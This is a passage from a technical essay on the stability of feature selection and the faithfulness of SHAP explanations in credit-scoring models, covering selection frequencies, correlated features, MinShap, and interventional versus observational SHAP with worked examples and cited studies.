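In the four-run example, each bill has a selection frequency of 50%, although every run selects one of the two. A threshold of 60% would remove both bills, leaving a set that none of the runs chose. Three interchangeable features would get about 33% each, and six interchangeable monthly bills about 17% each. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), which describes a software package for scientific machine learning, notes that selections vary most when features are correlated and the sample is small. It adds that when stability selection excludes a feature, this does not show that the feature is uninformative.

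One solution, suggested in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's paper, is to count how often a run keeps at least one feature from a related set. For the two bills, that frequency is 100%. Counting the bills as one feature when measuring set stability also raises it from 0.44 to 1. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem with a measure that accounts for correlated features.

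Larger groups of features are more likely to be selected by chance, because a group counts as selected when any of its features is. If a selector keeps each of six useless features in 10% of runs, independently of one another, it keeps at least one of them in 47% of runs. A researcher should therefore compare a group's frequency with that expected by chance for a group of its size.

### Why frequencies are hard to compare

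Selection frequency rises with the amount of data, even if a feature's effect stays the same. Suppose a selector keeps a feature whenever its estimated weight is at least two standard errors from zero. If the feature's true weight equals one standard error on 1,000 loans, the selector keeps it 16% of the time. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error, so the frequency rises to 50% with 4,000 loans and 98% with 16,000. A large bank and a small one could therefore report very different frequencies for a feature that has the same effect in both portfolios.

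The number of features allowed per run has a similar effect. *RobustModelMaker* counts a feature as selected when its importance is above the median for that run, so about half the features pass each time, however few are useful. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's formula would put the limit at 12.5 false selections among 20 features if half are kept and the threshold is the package's default of 0.7. *RobustModelMaker* omits error control because it doesn't always hold for nonlinear models.

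A feature's selection frequency across resamples is also not the same as its chance of selection in new data. Under the two-standard-error rule, a useless feature passes in about 5% of new datasets but in about 16% of bootstrap samples on average, because resampling adds variation to the chance patterns already in the data. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) compared bootstrap frequencies with selection rates in new data in a lasso simulation and found a clear bias in the bootstrap frequencies. Fitting the lasso to subsamples over its whole range of penalties left the bias largely unchanged.

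### Selected every time for the wrong reason

A selection frequency of 100% can be a sign of an error in the data. Suppose a lender's file includes debt collection fees, which the lender records only after a borrower defaults. The fees leak the outcome into the model, so they will predict default almost perfectly in every half-sample, and any reasonable selector will always keep them. But they will be zero for every new applicant. Nested cross-validation, which *RobustModelMaker* uses, keeps the test loans out of the selection step, but it can't detect that the lender recorded a feature too late.

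Resampling also repeats any bias in how the lender collected the data. For example, *Variable reduction, sample selection bias and bank retail credit scoring* (Marshall, Tang and Milne, 2010) used bootstrap selection on data from a large British bank but corrected separately for bias from past approvals.

Corrupted values can have the opposite effect and hide useful features. Werner (2022), in *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness*, calculates the smallest share of cells in a data table that must be changed to make a selector miss every relevant feature. In the worst case, 1% is enough for a table with 99 features and one outcome, because the outcome column contains 1% of the cells. In simulations, less extreme corruption also did severe damage at very low rates. Werner finds that keeping a fixed number of the most frequently selected features is generally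 more robust than applying a frequency threshold, since corruption can push every feature below the threshold.

### A credit study with selection frequencies

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2015), in *Large Unbalanced Credit Scoring Using Lasso-Logistic Regression Ensemble*, counted how often lasso selected each feature in a public file of 150,000 borrowers, of whom 10,026 got into financial distress within two years. They expanded the file's ten original features into 80 by taking logarithms, dividing values into bands and adding flags for missing or unusual values. They grouped the other borrowers into 14 clusters of similar people, and each lasso model used one cluster together with a bootstrap sample of the distressed borrowers. There were about ten models, three-quarters of the number of clusters.

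Eleven features appeared in every model:

- **Late payments:** never past due, never 60–89 days late, never 90 days late, the number of times past due, and late payments per revolving credit line.
- **Revolving credit:** having any revolving lines, the share of the limit in use, that share multiplied by the number of lines, use above the limit, and a flag for unusual values of the share.
- **Age:** the logarithm of the borrower's age.

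Several of these features are closely related, but the selections were not split among them. This is probably because the samples are large (roughly 16,000 borrowers in an average-sized cluster) and the penalty was chosen for accurate prediction, which usually keeps many features. The frequencies therefore can't be used to rank the eleven features. The count also treats a tiny weight the same as a large one.

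Ten models are also too few to establish a frequency near 100%. A feature that the lasso keeps 80% of the time has an 11% chance of appearing in all ten. The error bounds don't apply either, because the models used clusters of similar borrowers instead of random halves of the data. A feature missing from one model may be less useful for that type of borrower.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much AUROC fell when they shuffled each feature's values. Shuffling caused a drop of more than one percentage point for three features: never having been past due, disposable income, and the share of the limit in use multiplied by the number of lines. The researchers say that the two measures agree strongly on the most important features. Yet disposable income, which they call a crucial factor, is not among the eleven features that every model kept, so a lender that used only those eleven would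 have left it out.

Other credit researchers have used resampling mainly to choose features. *Variable Selection with Scalable Bootstrap in Generalized Linear Model for Massive Data* (2016) applied the group lasso to credit card records from a Taiwanese bank. The group lasso keeps or drops all the flags of a categorical feature together, so the selection count for a feature such as repayment status is not divided among its categories. An ordinary bootstrap and a faster version for very large datasets selected the same seven features, including whether the bank had ever forced the customer to stop using a card. In *Bootstrap variable selection for corporate distress prediction*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined the bootstrap with the lasso, stepwise selection and best-subset selection on data from Chinese manufacturers for 2013 to 2018, and favoured the lasso.

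### MinShap and stability selection

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) offers an alternative to repeated runs for making selection more stable. It applies the Shapley formula to predictive performance, but uses the minimum of a feature's contributions across all orders of revealing the features, rather than the average. A feature is selected only if it improves the predictions in every order, including those in which it comes last.

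A chain of three features illustrates the difference between Shapley values and MinShap. The second feature is the first plus noise, the third is the second plus noise, and the outcome is the third plus noise. The Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, so all three features get some credit. But once the third feature is known, the other two add no information about the outcome. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only the third feature.

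Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap with stability selection on simulated data with 20 features and 3,000 cases. For stability selection they used half-samples, a threshold of 0.8 and three selectors, which were the lasso, LOCO and GCM. LOCO retrains the model without a feature and measures the loss of accuracy. GCM predicts both the feature and the outcome from the other features, and tests whether the errors are correlated. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the sets selected in 100 simulations. The score before each arrow is for a single run of the selector, and the score after it is with stability selection.

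| Simulated outcome | MinShap | LOCO | GCM | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly linear | 0.98 | 0.71 → 1.00 | 0.84 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.85 |
| Nonlinear | 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.51 → 0.92 | 1.00 → 0.98 |
| Conditional interactions | 0.91 | 0.71 → 0.99 | 0.54 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 1.00 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 → 0.93 | 0.72 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Stability selection made LOCO much more stable in three of the four settings and improved its accuracy significantly. MinShap performed about as well as this improved LOCO in those three settings and better in the nonlinear one, and it was always much faster. Neither method was clearly more stable.

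High selection frequencies don't guarantee that the selected set is right, because a linear selector can miss the same interaction in every run. The lasso selected almost the same features every time in all three settings that weren't mostly linear, but its accuracy there was poor.

MinShap has its own problem with duplicates. If the August and September bills were identical, neither would add anything once the other was known. Both minimum contributions would be zero, and MinShap would drop both bills even if the model needed one of them. To avoid this, a lender would have to combine the bills into one feature first or test them as a group.

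## Reading mean SHAP and selection frequency together

When a researcher repeats feature selection, each run shows whether the selector kept a feature and, if it did, how large the feature's SHAP values were. Selection frequency and mean SHAP summarize these results across runs. Simple arithmetic links the two summaries, so they don't independently confirm each other, though papers often print them side by side as if they did. Their meaning also depends on how the researcher treated the runs that left the feature out.

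### Two means and the identity between them

Suppose a procedure runs R times and keeps feature j in K of the runs. Let Iⱼ(r) be the feature's mean absolute SHAP in run r, counted as zero if the run left the feature out. Then

[Iⱼ(1) + Iⱼ(2) + … + Iⱼ(R)] / R = (K/R) × [sum of Iⱼ(r) over the K runs that kept it] / K

A feature's mean SHAP value over all runs equals its selection frequency times its mean over the runs that kept it. Runs that dropped the feature add zero to the sum, so the two means differ only in the number of runs they divide by.

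For example, suppose all ten runs keep income, and its mean absolute SHAP is 0.20 in each. Four of the ten also keep the September bill, and its mean absolute SHAP is 0.50 in those four and 0 in the other six. Both features then average 0.20 over all runs, since 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20. But a lender that deploys one of these models gets either a model in which the bill matters far more than income or a model that ignores the bill.

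Under interventional SHAP, zero is the right value for a feature left out of a model, because changing an input the model doesn't use can't change its score. The identity also holds for signed averages if every run explains the same applicants, since including the zeros multiplies each applicant's average by the same factor, K/R.

Statisticians who average regression models face the same choice. In *MuMIn package, Inquiry on summary output*, Riggi (2016) asked an ecology mailing list about an R package that prints both averages. The package's "full" average sets a variable's coefficient to zero in models that lack the variable, while its "conditional" average uses only the models that contain it.

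Readers can't interpret a credit paper's mean SHAP values unless it says whether they are averaged over all runs or only over the runs that kept the feature. Suppose income has a selection frequency of 100% and a mean SHAP of 0.20, while the September bill has a frequency of 40% and a mean SHAP of 0.30. If 0.30 is the mean over all runs, the bill averages 0.75 when it is in the model and ranks above income on either mean. If 0.30 is the mean over the runs that kept the bill, its mean over all runs is only 0.12, and income ranks higher on that mean. Multiplying frequency by mean SHAP to get a combined score makes sense only in the second case. In the first, it penalises the bill twice for the runs that left it out.

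The identity applies only when the selector removes features from the model. It doesn't apply to the top-five counts from *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* or to the median rule in *RobustModelMaker*, because unselected features stay in the model. Setting their SHAP values to zero would discard contributions that the models used.

### High and low values

The mean SHAP value over all runs already reflects how often the feature was selected, so it is clearer to compare selection frequency with the mean over only the runs that kept the feature.

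If a feature's mean SHAP value and selection frequency are both high, models trained this way usually rely on it. The credit limit is an example, at least for models trained on the same Taiwanese accounts.

A feature with a high selection frequency and a low mean SHAP may have a large effect on a few applicants or a small effect on many. The bankruptcy flag discussed earlier had a large effect on 1% of applicants, but its mean absolute SHAP was only about 0.059. In a file of 100,000 loans, 1,000 borrowers would have the flag, enough for almost any selector to keep it every time. A flag for applying online that half the applicants have, and that shifts the log-odds by 0.12, would have almost the same mean and could also be selected in every run. These results are evidence that both flags carry some information about default, but to tell them apart, a validator needs the mean among applicants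 who have the flag.

When few runs keep a feature but its SHAP values are large in those runs, another feature has often taken its place in the rest. This could easily happen with the August and September bills. It would therefore be premature to drop the feature for its low frequency without first looking for a substitute. The other common explanation is that the selector kept the feature only when chance had exaggerated its effect.

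A feature with a low mean SHAP value and a low selection frequency can probably be left out of the model with little loss of accuracy, but it may still be related to default. In the Taiwanese data, for example, the flag for being eight months behind in April was too rare for the models to learn much from it.

Caraker and colleagues make a similar fourfold division in the plot that accompanies DASH, with their instability index in place of selection frequency. The two are closely related. If a feature has the same SHAP values in every model that keeps it, and a share f of the models does, the index is

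√[(1 − f)/f]

This gives an index of 0 for a feature selected in every model, 0.33 at a frequency of 90%, 1 at 50% and 3 at 10%. However, their labels for the four regions are stronger than the evidence supports. They call a feature with low importance and a low index "confirmed unimportant", and the bankruptcy flag could well get that label.

### Two bills that look weak separately

Suppose every run keeps exactly one of the two bills, each bill is kept in half of the runs, and the kept bill has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.60.

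| Feature | Selection frequency | Mean when kept | Mean over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| August bill | 50% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| September bill | 50% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Either bill | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each bill looks weaker than income in both selection frequency and mean SHAP value over all runs, but the two bills together matter more. In *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, Sauerbrei, Perperoglou and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem in medical statistics and say that researchers seem to widely ignore it.

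The last row can't be calculated from the two rows above it. If the selector had chosen each bill independently, a quarter of the runs would have kept neither, and the group's frequency would be 75%. A researcher therefore has to report how often the runs kept both.

*Selection of variables for multivariable models* (Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a study of heart disease in 4,769 Austrian men. Backward elimination, which starts with every variable and repeatedly drops the least significant one, kept diabetes in 39.0% of half-samples and triglycerides, a type of blood fat, in 32.3%. It kept both in only 5.5%, less than half the 12.6% expected if the two were selected independently, so at least one was kept in about 66%. The model fitted to the full data kept diabetes and dropped triglycerides, a preference that Wallisch and colleagues call arbitrary.

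Counting by group requires someone to define the groups. In *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022), Faletto and Bien also replace each important group with a weighted average of its features, so a lender would use one blended bill in later models. Zhang, Bien and Taeb avoid fixed groups in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025). For a single feature, their measure is the share of its variance that a linear combination of the selected features can reproduce, averaged over runs. If the two bills have a correlation of 0.98, the August bill scores 1 when a run keeps it and at least 0.98² = 0.96 when the run keeps the September bill. Its stability is then about 0.98, compared with a selection frequency of 0.50.

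In one of their simulations, with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection kept no features and had a mean squared error of 17.38. Counting by cluster kept eight features and cut the error to 9.20, and the new method kept 12 and cut it to 0.32. The drawback is that a useless feature also scores highly if it closely resembles a useful one. This doesn't harm prediction, but you can't tell from a high score which of two similar features matters.

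### Why the two numbers are not independent evidence

Mean SHAP values and selection frequency are usually computed from the same loans, so a high rank on both is usually not two independent pieces of evidence for a feature. If borrowers with large August bills happened to default unusually often in one lender's sample, most half-samples would contain part of that chance pattern. It would raise both the selection frequency and the SHAP values of the August bill. Independent evidence would have to come from other loans.

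Mean SHAP and selection frequency also often come from the same fitted models. For example, suppose the median rule in *RobustModelMaker* uses mean absolute SHAP as the importance score. If a feature's score is normally distributed with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.05, and the median is always 0.12, the feature is above the median in about 95% of runs. Anyone who knows the mean and standard deviation can calculate this frequency, so it adds no new information.

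Sometimes mean SHAP is the selection criterion. Llop Torrent, Visani and Bagli (2020), in *PSD2 AI Explainable Model for Credit Scoring*, built 106 features from customers' bank transactions. Whenever two had a correlation above 0.95, they removed the one that came later in the table, which left 79. They then trained a boosted-tree model with CatBoost and kept the 20 features with the highest mean absolute SHAP. If they repeated this procedure, a feature's selection frequency would be the share of runs in which its mean absolute SHAP ranked in the top 20.

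If two features had a correlation well above 0.95, the correlation filter would remove the same one in every run because of its place in the table. That feature would have a selection frequency of 0% and the other up to 100%, and nothing in the results would show that the choice between them was arbitrary.

### How selection inflates the mean

Selectors tend to keep a weak feature in the runs where chance has made it look strong. The mean over those runs therefore exaggerates its effect. Take the earlier selector that keeps a feature when its estimated weight is at least two standard errors from zero, and apply it to many new datasets:

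| Loans | True weight, in standard errors | Selection frequency | Mean when kept ÷ true value | Mean over all runs ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 16% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 50% | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| 16,000 | 4 | 98% | 1.01 | 0.99 |

In a linear model, mean absolute SHAP is proportional to the size of the weight, so it is distorted in the same way. With 1,000 loans, the mean over the runs that kept the feature is two and a half times the true value, while the mean over all runs is less than half the true value. Neither mean estimates the feature's effect well unless the selection frequency is close to 100%.

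Wallisch and colleagues measured this inflation in the heart study by using the identity in reverse. They averaged each variable's weight over 1,000 bootstrap samples, counting the weight as zero where the procedure had dropped the variable, and divided by the selection frequency. They then compared the result with the variable's weight in a model containing every variable. The excess was 0.85% for age, which was in every selected model, 45% for diabetes, and 333% for glucose in urine, which was selected in only 6.7% of half-samples. The excess did not always rise as selection frequency fell, since body mass index had a frequency of 11.3% and an excess of 37%.

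The inflation also depends on the selector. The lasso pulls weights towards zero as it selects, which reduces the inflation and can more than cancel it.

Wallisch and colleagues recommend half-samples for estimating selection frequency and bootstrap samples for estimating the inflation. Both recommendations are sensible, but the identity is exact only when the frequency and the mean come from the same runs. A researcher who follows this advice should therefore report the mean over all runs directly instead of multiplying.

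### Ten Lending Club features

Schwartz and colleagues used SHAP to choose features for a simpler model. They trained XGBoost with 87 features on Lending Club loans issued up to July 2015 and tested it on loans from August 2015 to December 2018. About 20% of the borrowers defaulted. They ranked the features by SHAP and refitted two kinds of transparent model on the top-ranked features.

One was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up their heights to get the log-odds score. The other, penalised logistic tree regression, is a logistic regression that also uses yes/no features taken from very small decision trees. It predicted less well than both XGBoost and the EBM. A chart of performance against the number of features shows little improvement beyond ten. The exact AUROCs they give are for all 87 features and for 20:

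| Features | Logistic regression | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 87 | 0.6653 | 0.6687 | 0.6744 |
| Top 20 by SHAP | – | 0.6641 | 0.6720 |
| 20 after a correlation check | – | 0.6658 | 0.6725 |

The EBM lost only 0.0024 when it went from 87 features to 20, so the case for a smaller model is stronger than the case for these particular features. Even plain logistic regression came within 0.01 of the best model, which suggests that many different sets of features would predict about equally well on these loans.

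The reduction from 87 to ten is also less drastic than it sounds. Schwartz and colleagues gave each category its own flag, and because Lending Club operated in nearly every American state, around 50 of the 87 features are probably flags for the borrower's state. The ten at the top of the XGBoost ranking come from eight original variables:

- the FICO credit score
- the loan amount
- annual income
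- the debt-to-income ratio
- the purpose of the loan (two flags, for credit cards and debt consolidation)
- home ownership (two flags, for renting and having a mortgage)
- a missing length of employment
- an address in New York

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that correlated features make a SHAP ranking hard to trust. To address this, they looked for highly correlated pairs among the top 25 features and removed the lower-ranked one, unless it was in the top ten. They kept the top ten because removing one often made the predictions worse. They repeated the process until they had a revised set of 20 features.

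The remedy improved the AUROC by 0.0017 for XGBoost and 0.0005 for the EBM, differences so small that another training sample might reverse them. It also relies on the ranking it is meant to correct. If a feature had lost most of its importance to a close substitute and fallen to 40th place, the check would not have included it.

There is some evidence that the ranking is stable. The EBM's own importance scores put the same ten features at the top, and logistic regression agreed on nine of them. But all three models learned from the same loans, and Schwartz and colleagues made the selection only once, so they have no selection frequencies. A lender could obtain them as follows:

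1. Draw a random half of the loans issued up to July 2015.
2. Train XGBoost on them, rank the 87 features by mean absolute SHAP, and keep ten.
3. Refit the EBM on those ten features and measure its AUROC on the later loans.
4. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each feature, and each original variable, is among the ten.

The FICO score and the loan amount would probably be selected nearly every time. Another state or loan purpose might often replace the New York flag, which is in tenth place. If the AUROC hardly changed when that happened, the lender would know that the features at the bottom of the list are interchangeable and could choose among them on other grounds, such as data quality.

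Repetition would still not make the XGBoost ranking describe the deployed model, because XGBoost only chose the features and the lender would score applicants with the EBM. Interaction terms improved the EBM's F1 score, another measure of accuracy, by at most 0.4%. Without them, an applicant's SHAP value for a feature in the EBM is the height of the feature's curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height over the background data. The lender can get the deployed model's mean absolute SHAP values from those curves and should report them separately from the XGBoost ranking.

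### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that explain predictions with SHAP or similar methods. Their one-paragraph example for a credit-risk model states, among other things, the predicted quantity, the 14 features, the 1,000 background cases, and a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. The checklist covers explanations of a given model, so a paper that also reports selection frequencies needs to add how features were selected and how runs that dropped a feature were handled.

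It is particularly important to identify the source of variation, because bootstrapping doesn't always involve retraining the model. Tiwari, for instance, calculated bootstrap intervals for the accuracy of a Lending Club model by resampling only the test loans. It also matters which applicants are used to compute the SHAP values. Caraker and colleagues use cases held out from training, because values from the training data would exaggerate the importance of features that the model had overfitted.

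The number of runs limits the precision of a selection frequency. If a selector keeps a feature in 4 of 10 independent runs, the 95% interval for its long-run frequency is about 12% to 74%. If it keeps the feature in 40 of 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 30% to 50%.

For the September bill in the invented example, a complete entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runs | 100, of which 50 kept the bill |
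| Source of variation | A new random half of the training loans in each run, with the same settings and seed |
| Selector | Lasso, stopped at ten features; SHAP played no part in the selection |
| Background data | 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, including refused ones, the same in every run |
| Applicants explained | 5,000 held out from training, the same in every run |
| Scale | Log-odds; interventional SHAP; absolute values averaged within each run |
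| Mean SHAP | 0.60 over the runs that kept the bill; 0.30 over all runs, with zeros for the rest |
| Spread | From 0.45 to 0.78 in the runs that kept the bill |
| Correlated group | August and September bills, correlation 0.98; every run kept exactly one; group mean 0.60 |

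## Whether SHAP values describe what the model computes

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what a given model computes, which is different from being stable. In the earlier example with two nearly identical features, model A uses only x₁ and model B uses only x₂, but they predict equally well. "This model relies on x₁" is true of A and false of B. Averaging the two models' importances gives a more stable result, but it describes neither model correctly.

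Measures of stability can't show whether SHAP values describe what the model computes. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index equal to 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation after small changes to the inputs, the data or the model. A program that gave every feature the same importance for every applicant would have a Δ of zero and a perfect score of 1. Sengupta and colleagues therefore offer the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness.

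In the theorem about collinear features, "faithful" means only that a ranking matches each model's importance scores. Whether those scores describe the model is a separate question, and the answer depends largely on how SHAP treats unknown features.

### Interventional and observational SHAP

To calculate v(S), the average score when only the features in S are known, SHAP has to fill in values for the other features. Interventional SHAP chooses these values independently of the known ones, while observational SHAP chooses values that are likely given the known ones. For example, if the only known feature is an August bill of 50 thousand, interventional SHAP draws September bills from all the background applicants, while observational SHAP draws mostly bills near 50 thousand. The two methods agree when the features are independent.

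They differ most clearly when a model does not use a feature. Suppose the score equals x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are standard normal features with correlation ρ.

| Known features | v, interventional | v, observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | ρx₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

The two methods differ only in the third row. Among applicants with a given x₂, the average of x₁ is ρx₂, so observational SHAP takes ρx₂ as the expected score when only x₂ is known. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives x₂ an observational SHAP value of ½[(ρx₂ − 0) + (x₁ − x₁)] = ρx₂/2, which leaves x₁ − ρx₂/2 for x₁. The interventional values are 0 for x₂ and x₁ for x₁.

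The mean absolute SHAP values are:

| Correlation | Interventional: x₁ | Interventional: x₂ | Observational: x₁ | Observational: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.98 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Changing x₂ never changes a score. At a correlation of 0.98, however, the observational SHAP values suggest that the model relies on both features about equally, which is wrong as a description of the formula.

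Observational SHAP depends only on the scores of realistic applicants, so models that score those applicants almost identically get almost identical values. Models A and B would both get roughly 0.40 for each feature, while their interventional values are (0.80, 0) and (0, 0.80). Observational SHAP therefore has the advantage of being more stable across equally good models, but it credits features that a model doesn't use.

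*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect on real data. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in an American health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Observational SHAP gave body mass index a share of the predictions even though the model did not use it, and reduced the shares of the other features. The researchers suggest that this could help detect bias. A lender that had removed a protected characteristic from its model could check whether the remaining features stand in for it. The researchers note that a simple analysis of correlations could also do that.

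Observational SHAP values also depend on which features the analyst lists. In the earlier example with an interaction, the missed payment had a SHAP value of 1.5 and the nearly exhausted limit had 1.0. Suppose the analyst lists the limit twice under different names. Under observational SHAP, knowing one copy gives the same information as knowing both, so the copy considered second adds nothing. By a formula in Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, the missed payment's value rises to 1.67 and the two copies get 0.42 each. The limit's total falls from 1.0 to 0.83, although no applicant's score has changed.

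### The case for interventional SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP in its observational form. Because observational values are hard to compute, they approximated them by treating the features as independent, which gives interventional values. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that SHAP should have been defined by the interventional values in the first place.

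The argument for interventional SHAP starts from the fact that a model is a program whose inputs cause its output, so we can find out what an input does by setting it to a chosen value and watching the output. Setting one input by hand doesn't change the others, so they should keep their usual distribution, and interventional SHAP draws their values from that distribution. The argument relies on a distinction between an applicant's actual income and the number typed into the program. Typing a different number doesn't change the applicant's debts, so the explanation needs no theory of how income and debt affect each other in the world.

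Janzing and colleagues also clarify the null player axiom, which gives zero to a feature that never changes v. Under observational SHAP, a feature the model doesn't use can still change v, as x₂ did above, so the axiom doesn't guarantee it a zero. Only interventional SHAP guarantees a zero for every unused feature, though lenders could easily think the axiom itself does.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024), written at the American bank Capital One, raises another objection to observational SHAP. With two features, the observational values are the average of those obtained by assuming that x₁ causes x₂ and those obtained by assuming the reverse. Rozenfeld concludes that observational SHAP treats correlation as causation and is unsound. This seems too strong, because a lender can use x₂ to guess a score without believing that x₂ causes anything, and observational SHAP divides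 the improvement in that guess among the features. The objection does hold against reading the values as a description of how the model works.

Chen and colleagues tested the two forms on credit data. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another in rank order. They recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the other.

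This result was guaranteed because, in a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average lowers the log-odds by β(x − mean), which is the feature's interventional SHAP value. The applicant in the earlier linear example had SHAP values of 1.20 for missed payments, 0.75 for utilisation and 0.50 for income. Setting these features to their averages in that order takes the score from −0.55 to −1.75, −2.50 and −3.00, and no other order can lower it faster. The experiment is still useful because it shows that the observational ranking does much worse on real loans, so the choice between the two rankings matters in practice. In a boosted model with interactions, the interventional ranking would not be guaranteed to lower the score fastest.

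Chen and colleagues do not recommend interventional SHAP for every purpose. They also took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso. Observational SHAP found more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP did, because it assigned importance to genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated one. But interventional SHAP did about as well once they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the data can therefore often change the model and keep using interventional SHAP, which is simpler.

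### Applicants who could not exist

Interventional SHAP also has a serious drawback, which is that its explanations can include the model's scores for combinations of feature values that nobody could have. Suppose a person's debt payments and income give a debt-to-income ratio of 25%. If the ratio is the unknown feature, interventional SHAP may combine this person's payments and income with another applicant's ratio of 60%.

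Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) object to this in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, because a model has learned nothing about combinations of features that never occur in its training data, so its scores for them are a poor basis for explaining a real person's score. They propose estimating how the unknown features are distributed given the known ones, and drawing values from that distribution. Kumar and colleagues agree that implausible inputs are a problem, but point out that an exact observational calculation needs a separate distribution for every subset of features. In practice the analyst has to build a second model, of the applicants, and any errors in it will affect the explanation of the credit-scoring model.

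A small example shows how much implausible inputs can matter. Suppose one flag records whether an applicant has a mortgage and another records whether the mortgage balance is above zero. The flags always agree, and half of the applicants have both. A simple model adds 1 to the score if the mortgage flag is set. Another model does the same, but would add a further 2 for a mortgage without a balance. Since no such applicant exists, the two models give everyone the same score. For an applicant with both flags, the SHAP values are:

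| Method and model | Mortgage flag | Balance flag |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, simple model | 0.50 | 0 |
| Interventional, model with the extra rule | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Observational, either model | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The interventional values accurately describe the formula, including a rule that has never affected anyone. A validator might want to know about that rule because a data error could trigger it, but it would only confuse the applicant. Rozenfeld treats such cases as practical problems, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, that analysts can often reduce. For a ratio, for example, they can recalculate it whenever SHAP changes the income or the payments, and give SHAP values only to those two inputs.

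Because interventional explanations rely partly on scores for unrealistic inputs, someone can also build a model that deliberately misleads them.

### Trees that compute the same scores

The original TreeSHAP algorithm, which follows both branches when a tree tests an unknown feature, fits neither definition exactly. Kumar and colleagues class it as observational, but note that it can't attribute influence to features the model doesn't use. The algorithm's estimates also depend on the order in which a tree tests its features, even when that order doesn't affect the scores.

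Suppose 40% of borrowers have both a missed payment and a nearly exhausted limit, 40% have neither, and 10% have each one alone. A tree gives a score of 1 to borrowers with both and 0 to everyone else. It can test either feature first. For a borrower with both:

| Method | Missed payment | Exhausted limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original TreeSHAP, payment tested first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Original TreeSHAP, limit tested first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
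| Interventional SHAP, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Observational SHAP, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the tree tests the payment first, the algorithm can use the payment to improve its estimate of the limit, because the tree stores how many borrowers with a missed payment also have an exhausted limit. It can't use the limit to improve its estimate of the payment, because the payment split comes earlier. As a result, one feature's SHAP value is three times the other's, even though both features affect the scores in the same way.

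A boosted model adds up many trees with different orders, which probably evens out some of this. A lender can avoid the problem by using the interventional version of TreeSHAP, which needs background data. Janzing and colleagues note that the SHAP software's tree explainer had already been changed in this direction by 2019.

### When contributions cancel

Even exact interventional SHAP values can hide a feature's effect. Suppose a model adds 1 to the score when either the applicant reports a mortgage or the credit bureau lists one, but not both, because a mismatch suggests an error or a false statement. An applicant with both flags set and a reference applicant with neither both score 0. Setting either flag raises the score by 1 if the other is unset and lowers it by 1 if the other is set. SHAP averages these two changes, so each flag gets a value of 0 even though the model uses both.

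If SHAP reveals the reported mortgage first, the score rises from 0 to 1. If it reveals the bureau's record first, adding the reported mortgage lowers the score from 1 to 0. The average of +1 and −1 is 0, so the reported mortgage has a SHAP value of 0, and the same calculation gives 0 for the other flag. Yet changing either flag alone would raise this applicant's score by 1.

The zeros correctly divide up the difference between the two applicants' scores, which is zero. They also depend on the reference. If the background data contained equal numbers of all four combinations, each flag would get −0.25. Averaging absolute SHAP values over applicants also usually gives a positive result, because someone with only a reported mortgage has a SHAP value of 1 for that flag against the original reference. But suppose that half of a lender's past applicants had both flags, half had neither, and the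 lender uses them as background data. Both flags then have a SHAP value of zero for all of those applicants, and the validator would not learn of the rule until an applicant triggered it.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) state in *Null importance* that a feature that never affects the output gets a Shapley value of zero, but that a value of zero does not prove the feature has no effect, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. They do not claim that this is common, and exact cancellation is probably rare in a boosted credit model with many continuous features. Partial cancellation is a more realistic worry, since it would lower a feature's rank without producing an obvious zero.

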